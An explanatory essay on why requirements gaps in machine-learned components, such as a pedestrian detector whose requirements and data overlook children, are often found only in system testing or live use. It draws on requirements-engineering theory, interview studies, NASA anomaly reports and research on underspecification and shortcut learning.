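# Why requirements gaps in machine-learned components surface late, in system testing or live use

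## Learned components, requirements and the order of testing

A requirements gap is an omission from the specification of what a system must do. It arises when the people writing the specification overlook a condition that the system will meet in use. Engineers try to find such gaps on paper before they build anything, but some surface only in the last tests before release or once the public is using the product. Machine learning can make gaps harder to find early because data replace much of the written specification.

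In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a camera films the road, a detector picks out the people in each image, and a controller applies the brakes when the detector reports a person close ahead. A programmer wrote the controller's rules. The detector is a *learned component*, which means that engineers fit its behaviour to data by training instead of writing rules. Here the data are street images in which someone has marked every pedestrian. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with the same pairing of a learned detector and a hand-written braking controller.

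Suppose the team specifying the detector describes pedestrians at length, including at night, in rain and under umbrellas, but never mentions children because it pictured only adults. A *usage situation* is a combination of surroundings, people, objects and actions in which people use the system. A child crossing a road in fog is one such situation, and this team has overlooked it.

### How a correct specification can fail

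In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how an omission of this kind can cause a machine to fail even when it meets its specification. Their 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, starts from the idea that requirements concern the world around the machine. In Zave's summary, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

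A *requirement* here is a statement of what must hold in the world when the system is in use, for example that the car does not hit people in its path. Jackson (1997) points out in *The meaning of requirements* that one can state a requirement without referring to the machine. A *domain assumption* is something the engineers take to be true of the surroundings, such as how much grip the road has, and meeting the requirement depends on it. A *specification* prescribes what the machine does at its boundary with the world, where images come in and brake commands go out. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, uses grammatical mood to separate domain assumptions, which state facts, from requirements and specifications, which express wishes.

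With D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation between them is

D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". If the world is as D describes it and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then R holds. Jackson, who writes E for the environment instead of D, also requires R to follow from the environment description and S "with no further knowledge of the environment", so these two must contain everything the argument needs.

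For the braking car, a simplified version might run like this:

- R: when a person is in the car's path, the car stops before reaching them.
- S: when the image shows an upright figure of adult proportions 40 metres ahead or nearer, the system commands full braking.
- D, first part: every person in the car's path shows up in the image as such a figure by the time the car is 40 metres away.
- D, second part: full braking stops the car in less than 40 metres.

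The derivation is sound. A person in the path produces a figure in the image, the figure triggers the brakes, and the car stops in time. But if a child steps into the road, the image shows a figure without adult proportions, so the system sends no command, exactly as S prescribes, and the car drives on. The system has met its specification, but the requirement has failed because the first part of D was false. That part can also be false if a person steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. Bennaceur and colleagues draw the same conclusion for learned systems in general, and they found cases of missed braking for child pedestrians in their simulated drives.

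In a real project, a team would probably never write down the false assumption, because any engineer who read "every person has adult proportions" would object to it. Without it, D is incomplete and the argument is missing a step, but a reader can easily supply that step without noticing what it leaves out. Nor can a team write everything down, since Jackson observes that a general statement about the physical world may be open to "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases".

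Engineers can limit the problem by declaring an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as city streets without snow at speeds below 50 kilometres an hour. They then do not have to design for conditions they have thought of and ruled out. But an ODD does not help with cases inside the domain that the requirements miss, such as a child on a city street in dry weather.

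These gaps can also arise without machine learning. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to leave. On a hot day the air conditioner starts, the engine speeds up, and the handbrake comes off. Air conditioning seems unrelated to handbrakes, so a team working on handbrakes would probably leave it out.

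*Gathering Requirements*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon University course on machine learning in products, reconstructs the software logic behind a real case, an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. The software allowed reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after touchdown, only if the sensors registered 6.3 tons on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The designers took these signs to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. On the wet runway the wheels did not spin up, the software overrode the pilot's attempt to use reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Van Lamsweerde is more guarded, writing only that the incident might have resulted from assuming that wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway.

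### Which test checks which decision

How early a team would discover such a mistake depends on the order in which it tests. Builders of safety-critical systems have traditionally followed the V-model, a development plan drawn as the letter V. The team works down the left arm, making decisions from the general to the detailed. At the bottom it implements the design, which for a learned component means collecting data and training. It then works up the right arm, testing from the smallest part to the whole product. According to the National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the purpose is to find errors as early as possible.

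Each test on the right corresponds to a decision on the left. The pairs below follow the US Federal Highway Administration's page *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, and the last column applies them to the braking car.

| Test, in order | Early decision it checks | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Detailed design of one part | Does the detector find the people in stored images? |
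| Integration test | High-level design, which divides the work among parts | Does the controller brake promptly when the detector reports a person? |
| System test: verification | Written system requirements | Does the assembled car stop for the pedestrians that the requirements describe? |
| System test: validation | Concept of operations, the first account of who will use the system, where and for what | Is this car safe on the streets where people will drive it? |

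A *component test* examines the learned part alone, usually on *held-out data*, which are stored examples that the developers kept out of training. A *system test* examines the assembled product before release, in simulation or in real surroundings. It includes verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Both are needed because a product can match its documents and still be the wrong product. *Live operation* follows the component and system tests, and is the use of the released product by or among the public.

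Because of this pairing, the team makes its broadest decisions first and tests them last. An error in the detector's detailed design is tested almost at once, while a usage situation missing from the concept of operations can go untested until validation. Until then, every test compares the car with a document that omits the same situation. Validation also follows a plan tied to the concept of operations, so it exposes a missing situation involving children, for example, only if someone brings a child-sized dummy to the test track without the plan requiring it, or if a test drive happens to pass a school. Live operation has no corresponding document in the diagram, and nobody selects the situations the car encounters there.

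The V-model does offer earlier chances to catch a gap. The Highway Administration's diagram puts a document approval between the steps of the left arm, and a reviewer who is a parent may ask at the first approval whether the requirements cover children. But catching the gap this way depends on what the reviewer happens to think of.

### Late discovery in ordinary software

Spacecraft software provides a baseline for how often requirements are discovered late in conventional software. It is written under strict procedures, by people who know that no one can visit the spacecraft to repair it. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski studied anomaly reports at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where staff file a report whenever a system behaves in a way they did not expect. They used 326 reports from integration and system testing of the twin Mars Exploration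 Rovers, and the 189 most critical software reports from seven spacecraft already launched, including Galileo and Cassini. Each researcher classified every report separately, and they then resolved their differences.

Requirements discovery was involved in 65 of the 326 testing reports (20 percent) and 25 of the 189 flight reports (13 percent). Some of these were cases of confusion, in which the software met its requirements but surprised the staff. In the other 38 testing reports (about 12 percent of all testing reports) and 18 flight reports (about 10 percent of all flight reports), a team learned of a requirement, or an interaction between requirements, that nobody had recognised. The teams changed the software in most of these cases and the operating procedures in the rest.

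In a follow-up using a larger set of 463 testing reports, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) counted 46 testing reports and 11 flight reports in which engineers changed the software to address a missing or incomplete requirement. In testing, the new requirements came mostly from subtle dependencies among software components or between software and hardware. For instance, one component had to wait until a motor had finished its first move. Of the 11 flight cases, four compensated for failing or worn hardware and seven responded to an unusual event. On one spacecraft, an outflow of debris blinded the craft for a time and made its position hard to determine, so engineers added a requirement to withstand such episodes. Assembling a system is enough to expose bad interactions between its parts, but engineers discover that it must handle an event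 like the debris outflow only if the event happens or someone imagines it.

The figures cannot be used to rank testing against flight, because the researchers read every available testing report but only the most critical ones from flight, and the spacecraft under test were not the ones in flight. All the missions also belonged to one laboratory. The studies do show that a careful organisation working with ordinary software kept discovering requirements during system testing and for years after launch, so late discovery is not unique to machine learning.

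### When the data are the specification

A programmer works from a written description of what a component must do. For a learned component, the National Academies observe, the specification is a set of training examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats data as an encoding of the component's specification. Engineers still use written requirements. In the method that Paterson and colleagues propose, they translate the safety requirements of the whole system into requirements on the learned component. From those they derive *data requirements*, which state what the training or test data must contain, in what variety and amount. A data requirement for the detector might call for several thousand pedestrians at night, at a range of distances. But the detector's behaviour comes from the images themselves, whatever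 the written requirements contain.

Such a specification is always incomplete because there are too many possible inputs to collect. A single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers, and, as the National Academies note, every possible frame can be combined with every possible reading from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Safety therefore rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should produce a response between theirs. For example, a woman of average height lies between the taller and shorter adults in the training images. The National Academies use the idea informally and warn that some learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying it. Even if the assumption held perfectly, it would help little with the child, because a four-year-old falls outside the range of adults in those images.

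Training images are only partly a specification. By Jackson's account, a specification gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Training images fill that role because the training procedure has little else to go on. A programmer who reads "brake for pedestrians" knows that children walk across roads and may ask about them, but training supplies no such knowledge unless the developers start from a model already trained on broader data. However, the images settle only the cases they contain, while a written rule of the form "whenever this is true, do that" covers every case of its kind. Two detectors trained on the same street images may score equally well on held-out images but respond differently when a child appears. This condition, in which many different trained models score equally well on held-out data but behave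 differently elsewhere, is called *underspecification*.

In ordinary software, like the spacecraft's, a missing requirement leaves a gap in the code and often in the test plan. For a learned component, the omission can also affect the data used for training and testing. If the requirements don't mention children, the training images may contain hardly any, in which case held-out images from the same collection will contain hardly any either. The developers could score the detector separately on each *subgroup*, a part of the data that shares a feature such as fog, but only if someone has thought of the feature and gathered enough examples. The data may still include some children, because cameras that film ordinary streets will record them whether or not the requirements mention them.

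The National Academies recommend that the team testing a component be separate from the team building it and write its own data requirements. If several teams draw up requirements independently and agree, they treat that as a sign that the requirements are valid. This sign is weaker than it looks, because two teams that both think only of adults can agree on requirements that omit children.

They also want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. This is one kind of *runtime monitor*, a check that runs during use and flags inputs or outputs that the component may not handle reliably. Engineers have to build the monitor from data too. Its validity depends on the training data varying in every way that a new input might differ, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. If the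 training images showed nobody shorter than an adult, the monitor may not flag the child as new.

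## How an overlooked situation drops out of the requirements and the data

Before a pedestrian detector is trained, someone writes the requirements and someone else turns them into an order for data. Drivers then record the streets, annotators mark the people in the images, and engineers throw out images that look unusable. If the team at the first meeting pictured only adults, any of these people might still notice that children are missing. But each step can also drop children from the requirements or the data, even after a camera has recorded them.

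Companies rarely publish their data specifications or labelling guides, so most of the evidence on these steps comes from interviews with practitioners. The studies of the car industry share several authors and draw heavily on Swedish companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. They also record what practitioners find difficult, but do not measure how often a situation is left out.

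### Overlooked, or assumed away

A team can miss a situation because nobody thinks of it, or because the team considers it and sets it aside, for instance by assuming that children cross busy roads only with an adult. Such an assumption is easier to catch than an oversight, because someone could have written it down for others to dispute.

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people, 11 of them from carmakers or their direct suppliers, about how they define the conditions in which automated driving has to work. They reported that teams do not always document assumptions about the surroundings as assumptions, so the developers of individual functions have trouble telling them from facts. For example, a developer who reads that pedestrians use marked crossings may not know whether someone observed this or assumed it.

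The natural place to look for a missing condition is the operational design domain (ODD), but the interviewees knew of no standard method for deciding when an ODD is complete. Even a phrase like "in good weather conditions" had no clear meaning. Two interviewees described opposite procedures. One starts from the intended use, explores where it takes place and then writes the ODD. The other starts from a first version of the ODD, derives uses from it and adjusts both until they agree. This adjustment removes contradictions between the ODD and the uses, but it doesn't add a condition that both omit.

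As a precaution, some developers start with a very narrow operational design domain (ODD) and widen it as they show each extension to be safe. This excludes only the conditions they know they cannot handle yet.

The best way to catch an overlooked situation at this stage is to write assumptions down, because a reader can then object to them. But if nobody has thought of children at all, there will be no written assumption about them. In SERC's *Data Requirements and the Green School Bus Problem* (2022), a talk from a systems engineering workshop, the speaker expects the systems engineer to know about such situations, being more aware than the machine-learning developer of the surroundings in which the whole product will operate. Developers know more about what the technology can do, but according to Heyn and colleagues they are too little involved in defining the context.

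### Silent and vague data requirements

A requirement can cover children even if its writers did not have them in mind. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, quote an engineer whose customers usually ask for a system that never misses a single pedestrian. That wording includes children, but it is little help to the person ordering images, who has to decide how many pedestrians the images should show, of what kinds and in what conditions. In this case, somebody leaves children out when translating the requirement into a data requirement.

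The engineer was one of 19 people the researchers interviewed in seven groups between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants came from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) analysed the same interviews in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, focusing on requirements. Participants could often work out how accurate a system must be from what it has to do, but found it much harder to work out what the data and labels must contain. One described a series of translations between teams in which things easily get lost.

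For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about data requirements, eight from five companies and two academics with industrial experience. The companies worked on telecommunication networks, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and deep learning for connected devices. Six interviewees described missing requirements for the variety of the data and missing criteria for its completeness. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

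A team needs a completeness criterion to know when it can stop collecting data, and a measure of variety to know how much its examples differ. Without them, it can count the pedestrians in its data but has no way to see that a set of 50,000 adults is missing children.

The number of combinations adds to the difficulty. A team might sort its pedestrian images by five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four distances and five postures, for a total of 5 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 300 combinations. Adding four age groups raises the total to 1,200. Collecting images for every combination is expensive, but a team that never thought of age has a worse problem, because it can cover all 300 combinations with images of adults and consider the job done. Including children as a category is not enough either. One participant quoted by Habibullah and colleagues asked, "Have I covered not just enough children,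 but also enough variety of children?"

Another participant explained that engineers can sort camera data by the conditions in the ODD to see where data are missing. This can reveal a lack of snow images if the ODD mentions snow, but it fails if the team defined the ODD to fit the data it already had.

In practice, the available data may determine the operational design domain (ODD). Heyn and colleagues list this dependence as a difficulty. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, keeps the same wording in its list, but its diagram shows the data requirements depending on the ODD instead. The quotations in the paper fit the diagram better, since one interviewee takes it for granted that the ODD translates into data requirements. Both dependencies could exist in the same company.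 The ODD should determine the data, but a team short of winter images may be tempted to leave winter out of the ODD, which is safe only if the car stays off the road in winter.

Ten interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are, especially since company contacts suggested whom to interview. For the longer version, the researchers also surveyed six people from a related project, who all agreed that research should find new ways to specify variety and completeness.

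### Collecting what is convenient

When a data requirement is vague, whoever collects the data decides what it means. Four of the ten interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, and Heyn and colleagues suggest that companies rely on poorly documented habits that developed over time. In the longer version of the paper, they reason that these habits are shaped by availability, convenience and past practice, and that critical scenarios can be left out of the data as a result. This is their interpretation of the interviews, and they did not check any dataset against its requirements.

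A contractor collecting data for the pedestrian detector might send out recording cars on weekdays from nine to three, starting from a garage in a business district. Most children are in school at those hours, so the recordings would contain few of them, even though nobody chose to exclude them and the contractor delivered every kilometre in the contract. One participant in Heyn and colleagues' car-industry interviews described an outside company that drives around collecting data to order. Another said that choosing where to collect data requires knowing where people will use the function.

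A situation can stay missing from the data even after the team has named it. A participant quoted by Habibullah and colleagues found it hard to collect images of animals, so engineers had to search the recordings for the few frames that showed one. Teams also simulate scenes that are too rare to reproduce in the real world, but a simulated scene includes a child, for example, only if somebody decides to add one.

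Checking the recording log for gaps takes less imagination. If the log gives the place, date, hour and weather of each drive, it can show, for example, that no car went out before nine in the morning. Someone still has to read it and think about who is on the street at eight to recognize what the data is missing.

### Labelling without a category

Suppose some cameras did record children. The annotators may be the first people to look at the images one at a time, and they work from a labelling guide. In *RE for AI in Practice* (RE is requirements engineering), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) studied the requirements behind such guides. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. The interviewees complained of ambiguous, inconsistent and changing instructions, and of too little money, time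 and staff. In 16 of the 19 interviews, they reported gaps in the coverage of edge cases, which are rare or ambiguous scenes that are hard to label consistently under the standard instructions. For example, it was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

An annotation guide written with adults in mind can leave annotators unsure how to label a toddler in a pushchair or a child sitting on the kerb. One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that annotators do not know what to do when something is not explicit. Another had seen hundreds of annotators interpret the specification differently, so that the same type of object ended up in different classes. Practitioners at a workshop voted consistency the most pressing labelling problem, and none voted for pixel precision, the exact placing of an outline.

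An unmarked child can do more harm than an absent one, because training then rewards the detector for ignoring the child.

Limited budgets and tight deadlines remove further examples. Interviewees told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often skip edge cases to meet quotas. Some teams could annotate only 20 percent of the data they had collected, and one interviewee said manual checks had been cut from 10 percent to 5 percent. Longer guides would not easily solve the problem, because guides often exceed 140 pages already, and one interviewee thought it contradictory to want instructions that are very concise and also cover every detail.

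Disagreement among annotators can reveal a situation that the requirements overlooked. A team can have two people mark the same images and compare the results, but an overall agreement score hides rare cases. If the two disagree about all 20 children among 10,000 figures but agree on the rest, their agreement is still 99.8 percent, so the team has to look at the individual disagreements. If both annotators skip the children, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

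Annotators can also reveal a gap by asking what to do. According to Saeeda and colleagues, teams frequently revise their instructions after a gap appears during labelling. By then the annotators have labelled some images under the old instructions, and unless the team has those relabelled, the dataset mixes labels made under two sets of instructions.

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a way for teams to settle such questions earlier. The customer and the annotation company first fill in a card that records the purpose of the data, the conditions of use and a plan for a representative sample. They then write separate rules for ordinary cases, edge cases and exceptions, such as scenes outside the ODD. A rule for exceptions could require annotators to report any person who fits no class instead of guessing.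 The evaluation is preliminary, consisting of one automotive case and a comparison with 18 known types of labelling error.

### Cleaning out the odd examples

Before training, engineers remove images and labels that look faulty, and a sensible filter can remove children far more often than adults. The height of a figure in an image, in pixels, is roughly

h = f × H / d

where H is the person's real height, d is the distance from the camera and f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres who stands 40 metres away is about 44 pixels tall, and a four-year-old of 1 metre is 25 pixels tall. If the engineers delete every figure below 40 pixels because small figures are often mislabelled, they keep adults up to about 44 metres away but children only up to 25 metres. A filter against blurred images could remove fog in a similar way.

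*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers trained eye disease detection models on images free of noise, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust. Other practitioners discarded data because information about its origin was missing. One, who worked on criminal justice in India, had to reject entire datasets that might have been relevant. These are individual recollections, so they do not show how often cleaning data removes a whole situation.

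The rejected images are worth checking, because an engineer who opens a hundred of them at random may notice the children without looking for them. A few practitioners in the same study did the opposite of cleaning and deliberately added noisy or altered images to the training data. One said this lowered the dataset's quality but made the model more robust.

### How long the problem can stay hidden

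Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research also studied what happens after a data problem goes unnoticed. They introduced the term *data cascade* for a chain of events in which a data problem causes further problems downstream and a growing amount of repair work. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, farming, lending and landslide detection. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes, and the researchers then counted the cascades described in each transcript.

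Ninety-two percent of the interviewees (49 people) had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent (24 people) had experienced two or more in a given project. The researchers distinguished four kinds of cascade, and one person could report more than one kind.

| Origin of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Typical cause | How teams noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 54.7% | Clean training data, but messy data in use | Poor performance after release |
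| Too little knowledge of the field of application | 43.4% | Developers make decisions about data that call for a specialist | Poor performance, or specialists consulted afterwards |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Data collectors have other duties and little reason to record carefully | Poor performance, or strained relations with partners |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Missing details about how, where and when people collected the data | Manual review, mostly by chance |

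Cascades caused by contact with the physical world took the longest to emerge, in some cases two to three years, and almost always appeared in production. In one road-safety project in India, the slightest camera movement, for example in bad weather, caused the system to miss traffic violations. In the United States, 62.5 percent of interviewees reported such cascades, compared with 56.5 percent in India and 42.9 percent in the African countries. The groups are small, but there is no sign in these figures that the problem is confined to places with little digital infrastructure.

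The example closest to an overlooked situation comes from wildlife conservation in India. A team released a model that predicted where poachers would strike, and patrollers disputed the locations. When the team discussed the problem with them, it learned that its data did not include most of the poaching attacks. The patrollers might have pointed this out before training if the team had asked. Without such early signals, practitioners relied on accuracy and similar scores, which measure how well a model fits its data but give little indication of how well the data represent the real world.

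The 92 percent is the share of interviewees who recalled at least one data problem with consequences, not the share of projects that failed. The two to three years are the longest delays that interviewees reported, and the study gives no average. The interviewees described their work from memory, and the pandemic prevented the researchers from watching them do it. The interviews date from 2020, and the researchers chose fields in which good data are often scarce. Data cascades also include much more than overlooked situations. In one project, the people collecting data often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes. This ruined the data, but nobody had overlooked a situation. The study is good evidence that data problems can stay hidden until a system is in use, but it does not show how many of those problems began with an omission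 from the requirements.

### When broad collection fills the gap

A situation missing from the requirements can still appear in the data. A team that drives through several towns at all hours and in every season will probably record thousands of children. If its annotators label every person, the detector can learn from those examples even though the requirements don't mention children.

Rare combinations are harder to obtain this way. If one pedestrian in 50 is a child, one in 100 appears in fog, and children go out in fog as often as adults do, then a million recorded pedestrians would include about 200 children in fog. A team that can label only part of its recordings might miss most of these, but the model can help to find them. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the team estimates how uncertain the model is about its outputs and uses this to decide which data to select next.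 Such a search could find children in fog even though nobody asked for them, but only if the recordings contain them and the model is uncertain about them. Gaps in a very large dataset can also go unnoticed, since nobody can look through all of it.

More recording does not help if the place, the season or the sensor rules the situation out. A practitioner who worked on clean energy in the United States told Sambasivan and colleagues that the team could not apply a model trained on satellite data from the Northeast to the target region because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different there. Another practitioner, in health care, questioned whether developers could take 90 percent of their data from one hospital and expect the result to hold for the entire world. More images from the same hospital would not have answered that question. A carmaker that records from May to August in a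 region where fog comes in November records no fog, however far its cars drive. A camera that stops recording in poor visibility to save storage would exclude fog all year.

Equipment at the place of use can have the same effect. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) describes a sensor unit for electrical switchboards. The unit uses a learned component to detect dangerous arcs so that a circuit breaker can cut the current. An arc's characteristics depend on the electrical load, so engineers who train the unit for one switchboard cannot guarantee that it will work in another with different loads, or in the same one after its parts have aged. Their choice of training and test data fixes the context in which the unit can perform.

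A team can find many of these exclusions by comparing its recording log with the ODD, without having to imagine the missing situation. If the ODD covers the whole year and the log ends in August, the team knows it has no autumn data. It can then send the cars out in November, at the hour when children walk to school, and see what they record.

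## What training does with a situation it never sees

Suppose nobody makes that extra drive in November, and the team trains the detector on images that contain no children. Training adjusts the detector's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Children have no influence on the weights, but the finished detector will still produce an output when a child steps in front of the car.

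### An average with a missing term

For each training example, a *loss* measures how far the detector's output is from the label. It is high, for instance, if an annotator marked a person and the detector reports an empty road. With n examples, where x₁ is the first image, y₁ its label, f the detector and ℓ the loss, training looks for the f with the smallest average loss:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

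If n_A of the examples show adults and n_C show children, the same average is

L(f) = (n_A/n) × L_A(f) + (n_C/n) × L_C(f)

where L_A and L_C are the average losses on adults and on children. Without any children n_C is zero and the second term drops out. A detector that would find every child then has exactly the same loss as one that would find none, provided they do equally well on adults.

A situation that is rare in the training data contributes only a small term to the total loss. If 20 of 10,000 figures are children, the average loss on children, L_C, has a weight of 0.002. Halving L_C from 1 to 0.5 lowers the total by 0.001, the same as reducing the average loss on adults by about 0.001. The National Academies observe that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones.

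A large neural network can often fit all 10,000 examples, including the 20 children, so that trade-off may not arise. But 20 children cannot cover every height, posture and winter coat. Engineers can also multiply the loss on each child by 50, which gives the 20 children the influence of 1,000 adults. To do this, they have to know which figures are children, and it has no effect if the data contains none.

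Tests of real detectors are consistent with this. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets. The detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the average difference in miss rates was 20.14 percentage points. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the best-performing methods it examined. It suggests that one cause is the scarcity of children in the data, since only 18 percent of people in France, where one dataset originated, were under 15, and children are often in school during working hours. But children are also smaller than adults and more likely to run or bend down, which could make them harder to detect even in a balanced dataset, and the tests do not separate these causes.

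### What decides the output instead

A detector produces a result for every image. If it was trained only on images of adults, it processes an image of a child using the weights fitted to those adults. Where the adult images don't determine the weights, the result depends on incidental details of training, such as the weights' random starting values or the order of the examples.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to judge whether a string of brackets is correct. One possible rule is to count, accepting any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. Another is to check the nesting, making sure that no bracket closes before it opens. They chose the training strings so that each satisfied both rules or neither, which excluded strings such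 as "))((" that pass the count but fail the nesting check.

All 270 models classified at least 99 percent of the held-out strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings of the missing kind. Sixty-six models accepted every one, as the counting rule would. Another 28 rejected at least 90 percent, which is close to the nesting rule, and 18 decided by whether the first bracket was an opening one. The number of layers and the use of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, influenced the outcome most. But in some cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

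Li and colleagues could partly predict the outcome by looking inside the models. Of the two- and three-layer models that showed a certain internal pattern on familiar strings, 96 percent rejected most of the unfamiliar ones. But the researchers knew which two rules to look for, whereas a team that has overlooked children would not know to look for a rule about height.

### The same omission in hand-written code

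If a programmer defines three types of road user, "adult", "cyclist" and "child", but writes instructions only for the first two, the compiler can often warn that a case is missing. A reviewer might ask what happens when none of the conditions holds, or the program might stop with an error during a test. A learned component has no unhandled branch to find, because the same weights process every image. The National Academies warn that the usual ways of checking software, including automatic code analysis and tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, may not be sufficient for learned components.

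Hand-written code is often no better in practice. The compiler can warn about "child" only because the programmer put it on the list. The braking rule in the earlier example, which commands full braking for upright figures of adult proportions, compiles without a warning. When the condition is false, the program does nothing, and a reviewer who also pictures only adults will approve it. The spacecraft engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reviewed their code under strict procedures and still discovered requirements after launch. Still, someone may eventually read the word "adult" in a written rule and question it, whereas a detector's weights contain no such word.

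### Equal scores, different behaviour

The best-known evidence of underspecification outside toy problems comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only small details, usually the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. They confirmed that the resulting models performed similarly on held-out data, then gave them *stress tests*, inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

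In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data. The stress tests used altered ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies, both in percentage points.

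| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict which copy would do best on altered ones. These differences are small compared with the drop in accuracy that all the copies share, from 75.9 to 19.7 percent. Most of that drop occurs because the images are unlike the training data, and the random seed adds uncertainty about its size.

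Copies of a model with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different answers for 51 percent of the images, compared with 16 percent for ordinary photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, so chance alone would produce some extra variation. After accounting for this difference in size, the researchers still found more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007).

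Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted an existing speech model to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, using six different seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words the models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, it differed by up to 8.57 points. A team that picked the model with the best held-out audiobook score would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the differences were 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

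They also tested whether more data would help. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours increased the spread between seeds by 37%. Training on 960 hours, which included more varied recordings, reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it. This suggests that variety matters more than volume, although a direct comparison of the two was inconclusive.

Seeds can affect behaviour even close to familiar inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the output. Its standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.8 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study of 50 seeds.

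### Shortcuts

An omission can also leave a misleading cue in the data. A *shortcut* is a rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not once the component is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

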